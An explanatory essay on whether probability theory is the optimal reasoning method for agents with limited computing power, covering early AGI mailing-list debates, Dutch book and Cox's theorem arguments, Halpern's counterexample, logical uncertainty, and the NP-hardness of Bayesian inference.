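# Is probability theory the best way for an agent with limited resources to pursue complex goals?

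## The question and the ideas it rests on

Probability theory is the mathematics of uncertainty. Many statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers also treat it as a standard of rational thought. In their view, a reasonable agent holds its beliefs with degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability. For an agent with beliefs about many connected things, obeying these laws exactly takes more calculation than any real brain or machine can do, so it is unclear how the standard applies to an agent that must act before it has finished thinking.

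In the 2000s a small group of researchers argued about this question on public mailing lists. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and reason across many subjects as people do. One of them, Ben Goertzel, granted on a list devoted to AGI that, by two classical arguments, one from the physicist Richard Cox and one from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, probability theory is the optimal way to reason under uncertainty. But an AI system does not always have the resources to reason optimally, so he asked whether one could show that, of all systems with a certain amount of resources, the most intelligent is the one whose reasoning comes closest to probability theory.

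The answer affects how the designer of such an agent should use limited computing power. If probability theory is the best way, the designer should use that power to approximate it more closely. If not, it may be better to use the power for other things, such as faster search or choosing what to think about, and to accept some inconsistent beliefs.

### Credence, probability and expected utility

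A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not tomorrow might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain.

Credences count as probabilities if they obey three laws. No credence is below 0. A proposition that must be true, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", has a credence of 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. A person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain breaks the addition law, because the two credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Credences that obey all three laws are called probabilistically consistent, or coherent. According to the Dutch book argument (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*), an agent with incoherent credences will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens.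 Cox argued from a different starting point in 1946. His result, as Van Horn (2003) describes it, is that only systems with the same structure as probability theory meet a handful of appealing requirements on reasoning about plausibility.

Beliefs also have to change as evidence comes in. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability of B. Bayes' rule follows from that definition in a line of algebra. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

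P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence at hand.

Somebody picks at random between an ordinary coin and one with heads on both sides, tosses it and reports heads. The prior probability that it is the double-headed coin is 1/2. That coin always lands heads and the ordinary one does so half the time, so the overall probability of heads is 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, which is 3/4. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (1 × 1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3, that the coin is double-headed, although many people's first guess is 1/2. Goertzel made a mistake of this kind in 2005, in a calculation about what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky (2005), replying to Goertzel in *Re: Hempel's paradox redux*, quotes his explanation that his wife had shown him the flaw by comparing the case to these two coins.

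An agent's credences affect its success through the choices it makes. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone offers a bet that wins $3 if the tossed coin is double-headed and loses $3 if it is not, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Before the toss, the bet is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 3, or $0 on average. After the report of heads, it is worth 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3, or $1 on average. An agent that left its credence at 1/2 would see no reason to take the bet, and by declining it would miss that average gain.

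An agent can easily assign credences to the outcomes of two coin tosses, but thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, and without some simplifying assumption the agent has to spread its credence over all of them. A resource-bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, as all known agents do. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, a paper in the philosophy of science, says that such an agent is usually modelled as an abstract computer with limited time and memory. According to the paper, there is good reason to think that these agents cannot follow the Bayesian rules exactly.

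### Intelligence as success

Goertzel's question depends on what "most intelligent" means. His working definition of intelligence is "achieving complex goals in complex environments", one of the seventy-odd definitions that Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. He discussed it in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of AGI. Goertzel explained that the definition allows any goal, as long as the goal is complex and the system achieves it. A machine that set out to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would qualify. Goertzel admitted that he found this goal stupid and would have liked a definition that reflected that. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of somebody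 with other goals.

This definition does not include how a system reasons. Consistency may help a system achieve its goals, but it does not itself count as intelligence. This makes the question worth asking, because if Goertzel had defined intelligence as rational reasoning, and rational reasoning as following the laws of probability, the answer would have been yes by definition.

The definition leaves open how much each goal counts, and Goertzel had noticed this by 2002. In messages from that year, preserved in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, he observed that a system with finite computing power will always achieve some complex goals better than others. If one machine plans better and another learns faster, neither is "the most intelligent" until somebody decides how to weight the goals. Goertzel thought the exact choice was unimportant for many purposes, because roughly the same approach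 works for any definition that equates intelligence with maximising some quantity in a changing environment. He was discussing AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, which may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. For machines of a fixed size the choice looks more serious, since a different weighting can change which machine ranks highest.

Pei Wang, who took the opposite side from Goertzel on probability, also began from a different definition of intelligence. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he defined it as the ability to adapt to the environment under insufficient knowledge and resources. An agent with unlimited computing power would not be a perfect case of intelligence in this sense, because it would never face the problem that intelligence exists to solve. Rules that suit such an agent therefore don't obviously apply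 to agents with limited resources. For Goertzel, by contrast, more computing power lets a system achieve more, and an unlimited agent is at the top of the same scale as limited ones.

### The disputants and the mailing lists

Goertzel wrote as an engineer building Novamente, a system meant to be far more general than his commercial work, which ranged from virtual dogs to predicting stock prices from news (Goertzel, 2021). Novamente used probability to reason about facts, and other methods, such as evolutionary learning and a simulated economy, to acquire skills and allocate attention. He held that probability theory describes an ideally rational mind and is a valuable tool for a limited one, but that the classical proofs do not show a limited mind should use it for everything.

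Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, was the strongest defender of probability theory among them. He held that every approximation should be checked against it, but conceded that nobody had yet shown when probabilistic reasoning is the best use of a program's limited computing power.

Wang had spent longer than either on a working alternative, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1995 Indiana University dissertation on it. He argued that a system short of knowledge and resources needs numbers to handle uncertainty, but that those numbers need not follow probability theory.

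Richard Loosemore distrusted the search for a clean formalism. He favoured building complete systems and varying their local mechanisms to see which were stable. A correspondent in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005) disputed his claim that nobody had tried this. Loosemore thought full intelligence might come only from messy, interacting mechanisms whose internal numbers cannot be interpreted as probabilities or as anything else.

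These people had been reading one another for years. Yudkowsky set out his theory of mind in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for a book that Goertzel was co-editing. Their mailing lists also overlapped. Yudkowsky sent *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) to SL4, a list about superhuman AI, to the transhumanist list Extropy-chat and to the AGI list.

The dispute over probability had already come up on SL4 in September 2005. Goertzel had suggested that probability theory gave the wrong answer to Hempel's paradox, a puzzle about whether a white shoe can be evidence that all ravens are black. He withdrew the suggestion but still objected, more broadly, that probability theory by itself offers no efficient way to allocate attention, form concepts or steer a chain of inference. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Re: Hempel's Paradox*, replied that this mistook a standard for a piece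 of software. On 1 January 2007, Goertzel (2007) wrote on Extropy-chat, in *what is probability?*, that perfect obedience to probability was only for minds with unrealistic resources. The exchange on the AGI list took place in 2006 or later, because Yudkowsky said there that he had tried to solve the problem in 2006 and put it aside. Goertzel continued to work on the question, and IEET's *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) features an interview about a paper in which he derived probability theory from assumptions of approximate consistency.

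### Three claims inside one question

Much of the arguing at cross purposes came from running together claims that can be true or false separately:

- The ideal claim: an agent with no limits on its computing power would reason by probability theory.
- The behaviour claim: a successful agent with limited resources will act, as seen from outside, as if it had coherent credences and maximised expected utility.
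- The mechanism claim: a good mind with limited resources should compute with probabilities inside.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed on the ideal claim. On Extropy-chat, Goertzel wrote that a completely rational individual's degrees of belief will completely obey the laws of probability, and that those of a partially rational individual will partially obey them. The second claim is a much bigger step than it looks. It is true by definition if "rational" means "obedient to probability theory", but if "rational" means "good at achieving goals", the claim comes close to assuming the answer to the question he later put to the AGI list.

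Later work has continued to discuss the behaviour claim. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines an argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. A system could behave this way without calculating probabilities. For example, a blackjack player who has memorised a good strategy chart draws and stands much as someone would who worked out the odds on every hand. Somebody had to calculate the chart, but a long enough run of trial and error could have produced much the same one without using probabilities.

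So the behaviour claim could be true even if the mechanism claim were false. Loosemore raised a possibility of this kind on the AGI list. He supposed that human concepts interact through numbers that nobody can interpret, and that the mind works this way because no tidier system can reach full intelligence. He asked what use it would then be to keep an AGI design close to a formal theory. Wang replied that uncertainty was only a small part of the design of an AGI, and that messy concepts might still follow some kind of logic at a deep level, though one very different from probability theory. Goertzel allowed that a limited system might have to use something other than probability to act in a probabilistically sensible way, but he doubted it. Loosemore complained that Goertzel had given no grounds for this doubt.

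Support for the ideal claim can also make the mechanism claim look more secure than it is. In the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser defended probability theory as an ideal that finite beings can approximate, and said he would build an AI to use computable approximations of it. Even if he is right about the ideal, the design could be bad engineering. A program that carefully approximates the ideal calculation may run out of time and lose to a cruder program that has already acted. To get from the ideal to the design, one must also assume that, for the given machine and goals, using computing power to calculate with probabilities gains more than using it for something else.

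## What the Dutch book and Cox arguments prove

Like Goertzel, advocates of probabilistic AI have often cited Cox and de Finetti to argue that probability theory is the optimal way to reason under uncertainty. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) objected to the word "optimal" because beliefs that break the conditions of these proofs count as irrational rather than second best. This matters for Goertzel's question because such proofs cannot rank limited systems by how close they come to probability theory.

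### The Dutch book argument

*Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) describes the game that de Finetti's argument starts from. An agent names a price for a promise to pay one unit of money if some proposition is true. An opponent may then buy the promise from the agent at that price or make the agent buy it. Since the agent doesn't know which side of the deal it will be on, it has no reason to name a price it thinks is too high or too low. The price it names is its credence in the proposition.

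Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. It will pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1.00 if A is true, and $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1.00 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.20, gets back $1.00, and is certain to lose $0.20. If both credences were 0.4, an opponent could buy both tickets from the agent for $0.80, and the agent would have to pay out $1.00.

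The philosopher Alan Hájek (2008), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, breaks the general argument into four premises:

1. An agent's credences match its betting prices, so that a credence of 0.6 in A means that it values the ticket on A at $0.60.
2. If a set of betting prices breaks the laws of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses money whatever happens.
3. If there is such a set of bets, the agent is open to a sure loss.
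4. An agent that is open to a sure loss in this way is irrational.

It follows that credences that break the laws of probability are irrational. Only the second premise, the Dutch book theorem, is mathematics, and it is proved one law at a time. An agent with a price below zero would pay somebody to take a ticket and might then owe that person $1.00 as well. An agent that prices a certain truth at $0.90 would sell a ticket on it for $0.90 and then have to pay out $1.00. For the addition law, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives an example with two propositions, A and B, that cannot both be true. The agent has a credence of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B". It buys the tickets on A and on B for $0.60 in total and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $0.50. If either A or B is true, the agent wins $1.00 and owes $1.00 on the ticket it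 sold. If neither is true, no ticket pays. It therefore loses $0.10 in every case.

This leaves open the possibility that every agent is exposed to a sure loss, in which case coherence would be no protection. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that no Dutch book exists if the betting prices obey the laws of probability. The idea of the proof is that a coherent agent accepts only bets whose expected gain, after subtracting the price, is zero or more. The expected gain of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected gains, so it is also zero or more. If the agent lost in every possible outcome, the expected gain would be negative, so there must be at least one outcome in which the agent does not lose.

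### Prices, refusals and packages

Betting prices depend on more than credences. The textbook describes a traveller who has £1.50, needs £1.70 for the bus, and will otherwise walk for 50 minutes in the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50, toss a coin and pay back £1.70 on heads. The traveller is right to accept, but anyone who inferred a credence from the price would conclude that the traveller's credence in heads was at least 0.88. A bet can also change whether the proposition it is about is true. Someone who is confident that they will buy no bets today should not pay 90p for a ticket on that proposition, because buying the ticket makes it false.

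Paying the bets in utility instead of money would solve the bus fare problem. But Hájek points out that the usual definition of utility rests on a theorem that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it had probabilities and maximised expected utility. If the defender needs this theorem to set up the bets, the bets add little to the argument for probabilities.

Schwarz repairs the argument differently, by imagining a second agent that has the same credences as the first but cares only about money, values every pound equally and always maximises expected utility. He sets aside propositions whose credence would change when the agent bets. If the credences are incoherent, this second agent will accept a Dutch book. Its desires are odd but consistent and its method of choosing is correct, so the fault must lie in its credences, which the first agent shares. Schwarz acknowledges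 that many of his assumptions can be challenged. For an agent with limited resources, the doubtful one is that maximising expected utility is the right way to get from beliefs and desires to actions, because such an agent may be unable to do the calculation. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) avoids this assumption by deriving a unique probability function from axioms about an agent's judgements of what is more probable than what.

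An agent can also turn bets down. If it rightly believes that nobody nearby is looking for incoherent people to exploit, the possibility of a Dutch book gives it no practical reason to change its credences. Defenders of the argument have a good answer, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. They treat the sure loss as a sign of an inconsistency that exists whether or not anybody bets. The agent values the tickets on A and not-A at $1.20 in total, even though together they are worth exactly $1.00, so it values the same dollar differently depending on whether it comes as two tickets or as cash.

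This version is more convincing than the bookmaker story, but it relies on the agent recognising that the two descriptions are equivalent. This is easy for A and not-A, but with two long formulas it may take more time than the agent has. Hájek says that this kind of rationality is an ideal for logically omniscient agents, which know every logical consequence of their beliefs. He asks whether failing to see an equivalence is inconsistency at all or only an omission. How much the ideal demands depends on the version of the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions require a credence of 1 only for the truths of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", while others require it for every logical truth.

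The argument also assumes the package principle, which says that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of what the bets are worth one by one. Schwarz objects that the argument for the addition law needs at least three bets, and that an incoherent agent which cares about the net result of all its transactions has no clear reason to make all three. The same problem arises in the small case. After buying the ticket on A, an agent that considers the not-A ticket by itself will pay another $0.60 for it. An agent that considers its whole position will see that it would be paying $1.20 in total for a certain $1.00, and will decline. It avoids the sure loss even though its credences are still incoherent.

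This way of avoiding a sure loss is hard for a limited agent. The net result of two tickets is obvious, but with tickets on many related questions there are far too many combinations of answers to check one by one. The agent avoids the work of making its credences coherent, but it has to do similar work each time it acts.

### Cox's theorem

Cox's argument has no bets or money in it. He asked what rules a numerical measure of plausibility must follow if it is to agree with logic and common sense. His own paper left some of its assumptions unstated, and later authors have stated them in different ways. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, reviews the debate and defends a version whose conditions come to roughly this:

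- The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number, and there is a highest value for known truths.
- Plausibility agrees with logic. Equivalent propositions have the same plausibility, for example, and tautologies have the highest value.
- The plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. If x is the plausibility of A given B, and y is the plausibility of B, some function F gives F(x, y) as the plausibility of "A and B".
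- Some regularity conditions hold. F has no jumps, and it rises whenever x or y rises (leaving aside propositions known to be false). The plausibility of not-A never rises when that of A rises. The possible plausibility values leave no gaps, and any three of them can occur together in a chain of three propositions.

The plausibility of "A and B" can't depend only on the separate plausibilities of A and B, though that would be simpler. On one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails are equally plausible, so such a rule would make "heads and heads" as plausible as "heads and tails", even though the first is just heads and the second is impossible. Van Horn considered nine candidate sets of inputs, ruled out five and chose the simplest of the remaining four. He admitted that he had no completely compelling reason for the choice, but he knew of nobody who disputed it.

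Most of the work in the proof comes from a plain fact about the word "and". "A and B and C" means the same thing however one groups it. Let x be the plausibility of A given B and C, y the plausibility of B given C, and z the plausibility of C. Grouping the sentence as "A and (B and C)" gives F(x, F(y, z)). Grouping it as "(A and B) and C" gives F(F(x, y), z). Equivalent propositions have the same plausibility, so

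F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is the associativity equation. If it holds for all values and F meets the regularity conditions, F can only be multiplication on a different scale. That is, there is an increasing function w for which

w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

This is the product rule of probability, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). A similar but longer argument about "not" shows that, after one more change of scale, the values of A and not-A add up to 1.

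So any measure of plausibility that meets Cox's conditions is a rescaled probability. For example, a program could store the square of each probability, such as 0.25 for a fair coin landing heads, and still meet the conditions if its rules for combining the numbers were adjusted to match. The theorem therefore limits how an agent's numbers relate to one another but does not determine what the agent should store or calculate.

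Writers still cite the result in strong terms. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes probability as "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths", under assumptions it calls natural. The regularity conditions look the least natural of these, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose F is the smaller of its two inputs. Then F satisfies the associativity equation and never falls when an input rises. But if B has a plausibility of 0.5 and the plausibility of A given B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the plausibility of "A and B" stays at 0.5. Van Horn's condition that F must rise excludes this case, and he accepts that the proof fails without it. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) starts from Cox-style axioms that require only that F never fall when an input rises. Taking the smaller input then gives possibility theory, in which "A or B" is as possible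 as the more possible of the two. Multiplying the inputs and also imposing the addition law gives probability.

The statistician Glenn Shafer also objected to representing plausibility by a single number, because it does not show separately how far an agent believes a proposition and how far it doubts it. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, lists this among several objections and sets out to prove a similar result from fewer assumptions. He requires neither real numbers nor a function F. His four requirements are that replacing a proposition with an equivalent one changes nothing, that defining a new symbol changes nothing, that irrelevant information changes nothing, and that a proposition is less plausible than any strictly weaker proposition that follows from it. Together they determine each probability by counting the combinations of true and false that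 the agent's information allows. If an agent knows only "A or B", three combinations remain and A is true in two of them, so A has a probability of 2/3. The theorem covers only finite problems in which the agent can state all its information as a logical formula.

### Halpern's counterexample

*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 1999) showed that the usual conditions are not sufficient when there are finitely many possibilities. Halpern's example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Their weights are 3, 2 and 6 in group one, 5, 6 and 8 in group two, 3, 8 and 8 in group three, and 3, 2 and 14 in group four. Halpern multiplied the weights in groups two to four by very large numbers to keep the groups from interfering with one another. The plausibility of a possibility is normally its weight divided by the total weight of the possibilities that the evidence leaves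 open.

In group three, the possibility with weight 3 has 3/11 of the weight of the pair (3, 8), which has 11/19 of the group's weight. The possibility's share of the group is therefore 3/19, so F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. In group four, the possibility with weight 3 has 3/5 of the weight of the pair (3, 2), which has 5/19 of the group's weight. Its share would also be 3/19, but whenever the evidence leaves all of group four open, Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from this possibility to the one with weight 2. The fractions 3/5 and 5/19 stay the same, but F(3/5, 5/19) is now (3 − δ)/19.

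Groups one and two turn this into a contradiction. Group one gives F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, and group two gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19. If F obeyed the associativity equation, then

F(3/5, 5/19) = F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19).

But the left side is (3 − δ)/19 and the right side is 3/19, so no change of scale can turn these plausibilities into probabilities, even though F is smooth and increases as required. The argument about grouping "A and B and C" applies only to plausibilities that occur together in one chain of propositions. A finite problem has only finitely many such chains, and in Halpern's example 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in one.

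Halpern's counterexample does limited damage to Cox's argument. Its plausibilities can be as close to probabilities as one likes, and Halpern conjectured that all the exceptions are in some sense close to probability, though he did not say how to measure closeness. He also did not suggest giving up probability, which he thought had many other justifications.

Halpern's follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), set out assumptions that restore the theorem. One option is to add an endless supply of irrelevant propositions, such as coin tosses, until the gaps between plausibility values close. Another is to require the same F to work across a whole family of problems. A third is to assume that F obeys the associativity equation for all numbers and that a matching equation holds for "not". Halpern also corrected himself, because Paul Snow had pointed out that Cox did assume associativity for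 all numbers. Snow wrote in a mailing-list message, *counterexample to cox* (1999), that the supposed counterexample was now resolved. Halpern thought the correction made Cox's theorem less appealing, since associativity and smoothness already make F a rescaled form of multiplication, without any assumption about belief.

Van Horn's defence is that a logic that works for only one problem has little value. It is reasonable to expect a general intelligence's logic to work for many problems, since it will face subjects its designer did not foresee. Van Horn also argues that finite problems can produce a continuous range of plausibilities. Suppose all one knows about a point is that it lies on the edge of a right triangle. The proposition that it lies on the vertical side becomes more plausible as the triangle gets taller and narrower. Each shape of triangle gives a different state of information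 about the same proposition, so there is no limit to the number of such states.

Terenin and Draper were less satisfied with the no-gaps condition, because it excludes even the roll of two fair dice. They instead required that the rules still work if one imagines the same events happening again. Repeating an event often enough produces plausibilities as close to zero as one likes, which fills the gaps without requiring the original problem to be infinite.

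Every version of Cox's theorem that Halpern knew of rules out belief with only finitely many levels. Van Horn remarks that Halpern never explained why anybody would want such a notion of belief. A machine with fixed memory may have to use one, since a credence stored in eight bits can take only 256 values. Rounding can also break the associativity equation. If an agent multiplies the plausibilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 and rounds each result to one decimal place, it gets 0.5 when it multiplies from the left and 0.4 when it multiplies from the right. Using more decimal places makes the error smaller but does not remove it. The theorem therefore applies exactly only to an idealised version of such a machine.

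### Davis's critique

Davis argues that even if all these conditions hold, the theorems show a designer little more than that some probabilistic model of the agent's beliefs exists. A general model of k propositions can need as many as 2^k − 1 separate numbers. A useful model needs far fewer, usually because it assumes that many of the propositions are independent. Neither theorem gives any reason to expect the agent's beliefs to fit such a model.

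He illustrates this with a job interview. Applicants take a ten-question test and need five correct answers to pass. Those who pass get the job 90% of the time, and those who fail get it 10% of the time. Alice writes a program that predicts an offer for anyone who scores five or more, and it is right 90% of the time. Bob builds a probabilistic network with 1,024 numbers to learn, and learning them accurately takes about a million examples. Carol adds hidden variables, which reduces the count to 84 but requires a more sophisticated learning method. Doug takes Alice's rule and writes "with probability 0.9" in front of it. His model is probabilistic and easy to use, but it adds essentially nothing to Alice's.

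Coherent models can also disagree sharply. Davis imagines showing people photographs of Catholic priests, all men, and asking how likely it is that all 400,000 priests in the world are men. One model starts with a 10% chance that all are men, a 10% chance that all are women, and the remaining probability spread evenly over the mixtures in between. After eleven photographs, the probability that all are men is 0.6. In another model, each priest is independently male or female with equal probability, so the photographs provide no information about the other priests. This second model is absurd for priests but roughly right for babies born in Brazil last year. Both models obey the laws of probability, and Cox's theorem gives no rule for choosing between them. Davis argues that someone who mixed them up would be far more irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, than the people in well-known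 psychology experiments who judged "A and B" more likely than A.

A good reply to Davis starts from Van Horn's observation that any system which is not a rescaled version of probability must break at least one of the stated conditions. We can fairly ask its designer which one, and why. If the program sometimes gives equivalent statements different plausibilities, that may be a fault worth fixing. Davis himself grants that where a well-grounded and effective probabilistic model exists, the standard rules will generally do better than other ways of manipulating its numbers. If some other calculation gives better answers, he thinks this "calls for some explanation", and that the model presumably has a bug.

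The reply makes a strong case for using probability as a check, as Yudkowsky wanted, but a weaker case for calculating with probabilities, because a designer with limited computing power has a good reason to break a condition that takes too much computation to satisfy. Van Horn observes that a procedure can always determine whether two propositions are equivalent in his sense. But the obvious procedure checks every combination of true and false, and each new proposition doubles the number of combinations. A program that skips this check will sometimes be inconsistent but may still be the better program.

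### What neither theorem covers

Neither theorem accounts for the resources that computation uses. Both assume an agent that already has its credences, and cover only whether those credences are consistent with each other. Terenin and Draper conclude that probability leaves no uncertainty about which system of reasoning to use, but add that there may still be uncertainty about whether a computation has converged on its answer.

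The arguments also leave the choice of prior almost entirely open. Van Horn's review discusses Shafer's example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Somebody who knows nothing and divides belief equally between "life" and "no life" gives life a probability of 1/2. Dividing it equally between "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" gives 1/3. Van Horn replies that these are different states of information, since the longer list includes the knowledge that life needs planets. But he admits that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and no agreement on which is right. His 2017 theorem does give a single answer, but for the priests, with no further information in the premise, that answer is the model in which nothing can be learned from the photographs.

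Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. For example, an agent with credence 0.99 that it will snow in Cairo tomorrow and 0.01 that it won't is coherent. Other arguments connect coherence with accuracy, but they need a measure of distance from the truth, which neither the Dutch book theorem nor Cox's theorem contains.

Cox's theorem doesn't involve success at goals, which was Goertzel's measure of intelligence. The Dutch book argument is more relevant because it is about losing money, but it covers only guaranteed losses. Hájek points out that losing a penny for sure is better than taking a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. A coherent agent with badly mistaken credences may take that chance because it thinks the danger is small, and it will then usually end up much poorer than an incoherent agent that loses the penny.

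## What consistency can mean for an agent that cannot compute everything

An agent that obeys the laws of probability exactly is certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of, whether or not it has had time to work it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic. An agent that obeys the laws of probability cannot be less confident of a proposition than of something that implies it, so if it is certain of the rules of arithmetic, it must also be certain of the claim. If the claim is false, the agent's credence in it must be 0. Someone who has not looked up the digit and has a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities therefore breaks the laws, even though it is hard to think of more sensible credences to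 have.

More ordinary cases have the same structure. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines offering the reader £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts the reader is sure of, so by the laws of probability the reader should be confident of it. Chess would be pointless for agents that met this standard. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both sides can force a draw. Two ideal players who cared only about winning would know which is true, so before the first move they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign.

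An agent can be uncertain because it lacks evidence or because it hasn't finished thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer that runs a known program and is about to produce an output. An observer may be unsure of the output because it depends on a coin toss the observer didn't see, or because the observer hasn't had time to work out what the program does. Learning the result of the toss takes new evidence, but the observer could work out the program by thinking alone. Bayes' rule describes how credences should change with evidence, but not how they should change when an agent learns something just by thinking, because the rule assumes an ideal agent that has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

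### Savage's problem and two responses

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for maximising expected utility, raised this difficulty for his own theory in 1967. To follow the theory fully, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would include the cost of thinking.

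The obvious extension is to treat an unfinished computation as an uncertain event and assign probabilities to its possible results. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), many attempts to axiomatise bounded rationality prescribe this. But making those probabilities obey the laws of probability also takes computation, so an agent that is short of time can't be expected to manage it. The agent would also have to spend time working out whether the original computation was worth doing.

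The philosopher Ian Hacking, also writing in 1967, relaxed the laws instead. In his version, credences have to be coherent only over the possibilities that the agent has not ruled out. A person who knows nothing about the 87,653rd digit has ten such possibilities, and a credence of 0.1 in each is coherent. If the person later proves that A implies B, their credence in B must be at least as high as their credence in A, but a lower credence in B was not a mistake before the proof. The Dutch book argument still works, except that the bookmaker now has to find bets that lose the agent money in every case the agent regards as possible. No such bets exist against the person with ten equal credences, but a bookmaker can find them against someone with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, as long as that person can see that the two are opposites.

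In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities over the sentences of a formal language. Later researchers have used his definition to describe the beliefs that a reasoner should approach as it thinks for longer. For an agent with limited resources, Gaifman later proposed local consistency, which applies the laws of probability only within the limited set of sentences that the agent is reasoning about at the time. An agent can achieve this if the set is small enough, but its beliefs about two overlapping sets may still conflict.

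Neither response tells the agent which credences to have before it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to Hacking. Under his rule, an agent can be 99% sure, for no reason, that a remote digit of π is a 9 and be as coherent as one that spreads its credence evenly over the ten possible values. Probability theory also leaves the prior open for ordinary questions, so Hacking's version is no worse. But it seems possible to do better for digits of π, since anyone can compute the early digits and notice that each value comes up about a tenth of the time.

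A designer also cannot give an agent every property that seems desirable. Gaifman suggested that as a reasoner checks more cases of a general claim, its confidence in the claim should approach certainty. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computer program, however long it runs, can even approximate the beliefs of a reasoner that generalises in this way, avoids extreme credences in statements that nobody has proved or refuted, and satisfies a very weak form of coherence.

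### How hard it is to calculate probabilities

The trouble with digits of π also arises with beliefs about everyday things, because there are soon too many combinations of answers to list. A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities an agent has to store by recording which propositions depend directly on which. Schwarz's example has three propositions: it is warm outside, the window is open, and there are people on the street. An open window is evidence of people on the street, but only because both are more likely in warm weather. Once the agent knows whether it is warm, the window provides no further information about the street. The agent can therefore store five numbers instead of seven. The saving grows quickly with the number of propositions. If there are fifty, and each depends directly on at most three others, 400 numbers are enough, instead of more than a thousand trillion.

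The agent still has to calculate answers from the stored numbers. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast method for every network would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with a solution that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

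The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find out whether any combination of values makes a long formula true, where the formula consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". This is one of the hardest problems in NP. In the network, a fair coin toss sets each variable, and further propositions build up the formula piece by piece until the last one represents the whole. The last proposition has a probability above 0 if some combination makes the formula true, and exactly 0 otherwise. A program that could always calculate this probability quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

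Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing an approximate answer is also NP-hard, even if the agent tolerates any error smaller than 1/2. Suppose a program can estimate, to that accuracy, the probability that the first letter is true given that the whole formula is true. Assume for now that the formula has a solution. If the estimate is above 1/2, the real probability is above 0, so at least one solution has that letter true. Otherwise the real probability is below 1, so at least one solution has it false. The program fixes the letter accordingly and repeats the process for the next one. Once every letter is fixed, the program checks whether they make the formula true. If they don't, the formula has no solution.

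The condition "given that the whole formula is true" is essential here. Without any evidence, a program can run the network forwards about ten thousand times, count how often a proposition comes out true, and usually get within 0.01 of the right answer. When there is evidence, the program has to discard every run that contradicts it. If the evidence occurs only once in a trillion runs, the program will probably discard them all.

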